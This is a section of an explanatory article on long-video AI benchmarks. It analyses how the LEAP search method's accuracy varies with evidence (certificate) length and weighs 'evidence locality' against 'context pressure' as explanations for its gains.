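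Results on other benchmarks loosely fit the same pattern. *GOPAgen* (2026) lists Deep Video Discovery at 68.6% on the long videos of LongVideoBench and 67.3% on those of Video-MME. Gemini 2.0 Flash, without an agent, scored 45.7% and 63.0%. The agent's lead is 23 points on LongVideoBench, where the evidence is short, and 4 points on Video-MME, where the long videos have a median certificate length of almost 15 minutes. The agent uses different underlying models, so these leads don't measure the contribution of search alone.

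Search can also make things worse. Lin and colleagues ran another agent, OmniRAG-Agent, on VideoOdyssey's audio-visual questions and got 26.6%, barely above chance. The same underlying model scored 37.9% when it simply read a sample of the whole recording. (They were testing a competitor to their own method, on their own setup.)

### How LEAP searches

Lin and colleagues' method, LEAP, trains a model to search. It divides a recording into ten-minute blocks and each block into eight windows of 75 seconds. The model goes through every block once, with few frames but all the sound, and scores how likely each window is to contain the evidence. LEAP keeps the three best windows from each of the three best blocks. The model then answers from these nine windows, with up to 32 frames each, and from an outline of the transcript.

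This raised Qwen3-Omni-30B's accuracy on the audio-visual questions to 53.7%, from 36.9% with an approximation of the benchmark's procedure. He and colleagues report 46.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that model had no special training or transcript outline. People scored 80.7%.

LEAP improved on the same model's baseline for 17 of the 18 task types. The exception was counting, as one would expect, since LEAP processes at most 11 minutes and 15 seconds of a recording.

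### Two explanations for LEAP's gains

Lin and colleagues then looked at the gains by certificate length. They used a version of LEAP with about as many frames as the baseline and no transcript outline. On the audio-visual questions, it gained 20.5 points at the shortest level and 16.7 at the longest, but only 3.0 between 15 minutes and an hour. They propose a different explanation for each end:

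- "Evidence locality" means that the answer depends on a small part of the recording, and a trained search finds it.
- "Context pressure" means that a model reading a whole recording has to spread a limited input over hours, so each minute gets very little. When the certificate fills most of the recording, almost any window lands in it, and the advantage comes from seeing a few windows in detail.

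The experiment compared LEAP with the same number of windows in random positions, and with a "montage" of 32 frames and short slices of sound from the whole recording. The same trained model answered in all three cases, without the outline. A "hit" means that at least one window overlaps the certificate.

| Continuous certificate length | Hits, LEAP | Hits, random | Accuracy, LEAP | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, montage |
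|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 60.7% | 9.4% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 39.3% |
| 30 seconds to 3 minutes | 69.2% | 20.5% | 49.6% | 39.0% | 39.3% |
| 3 to 15 minutes | 65.8% | 43.0% | 53.3% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 85.0% | 88.7% | 37.6% | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| Over an hour | 95.8% | 100.0% | 61.1% | 54.2% | 47.2% |

If evidence locality is right, window position should matter most for short certificates, and it did. LEAP was significantly more accurate than random placement on short certificates, but when certificates were longer than 15 minutes, random windows hit them about as often as LEAP's did.

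If context pressure is the explanation, LEAP should still beat the montage when position no longer matters. LEAP beat the montage by 14 points at the longest level, a difference Lin and colleagues report as significant.

The first explanation has better support than the second. Comparing the random windows with the montage is a cleaner test of context pressure, because neither involves any search. At the longest level, the random windows were ahead by 7 points, or five questions out of 72. That gap is half of LEAP's lead over the montage. The other half is LEAP's lead over random placement, which context pressure doesn't predict.

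Evidence locality also doesn't fully explain the results for the shortest certificates. Random windows missed more than 90% of these certificates but still beat the montage by 8 points, so about half of LEAP's 16-point lead over the montage at that level may be unrelated to finding the evidence. The model may have learned to answer from sets of separate clips, which would make windows of any kind work better for it than a montage. But random windows had no such advantage at the next three levels, so this can't be the full explanation.

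LEAP's best score, 61.1%, is on questions that require a person to watch more than an hour of video, but it processed less than a fifth of that footage. It therefore can't have verified most of those answers in the sense that certificate length measures. An automated checker could look most reliable on the claims for which it has processed the smallest share of the necessary footage.

### What else changes with certificate length

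As with the human scores, a trend across the levels wouldn't show that longer certificates cause more errors, because the levels contain different questions.

The most obvious difference between questions is their type. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.2% on counting and 70.8% on ordering, although both need about the same amount of video. Across the 14 types of visual question, the correlation between the model's accuracy and average certificate length is about −0.17. Excluding counting questions changes it to about +0.23, and the correlation for people's scores also changes from negative to positive.

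A change in the mix of question types could by itself lower accuracy at longer certificate lengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 61.5% on everything except counting. If counting made up 10% of the questions at the shortest level and 40% at the longest (invented shares), and length had no effect on accuracy for counting questions or the others, the model's score would fall from 58.8% to 50.6%, more than twice its actual drop.

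Questions also differ in how much detail they require. A question with a ten-second certificate may depend on the text on a sign, which the model can read only if it receives the right frame at a high enough resolution. If the question is about how a daughter's feelings towards her father change over a film, the model has many chances to pick up the general direction of the change.

The kind of video could also affect accuracy. The models did better on television, films and tutorials than on surveillance and first-person footage, so a level with more surveillance questions would look harder regardless of how long its certificates were.

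The position of the evidence could also affect accuracy. In a 109-minute video, a stretch of more than an hour always includes the midpoint, while a ten-second event can be anywhere, so a model that attends less to some parts of its input would be affected differently at different levels. Lin and colleagues found no decline in LEAP's accuracy on VideoOdyssey as the evidence came later in the recording, which is mildly reassuring. However, LEAP reads short, separately chosen windows, and a model that reads the whole recording in one pass could behave differently.

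Researchers could separate the effect of certificate length from other factors by asking the same question about different amounts of one recording, such as how many oat milk lattes a café sold in the first 5, 15 and 60 minutes. The camera, the object and the type of question would stay the same, and the model could receive frames at the same spacing each time. The count would still grow with the period, and larger counts may be harder regardless of length, so it would be best to include some recordings in which most of the sales happen early.
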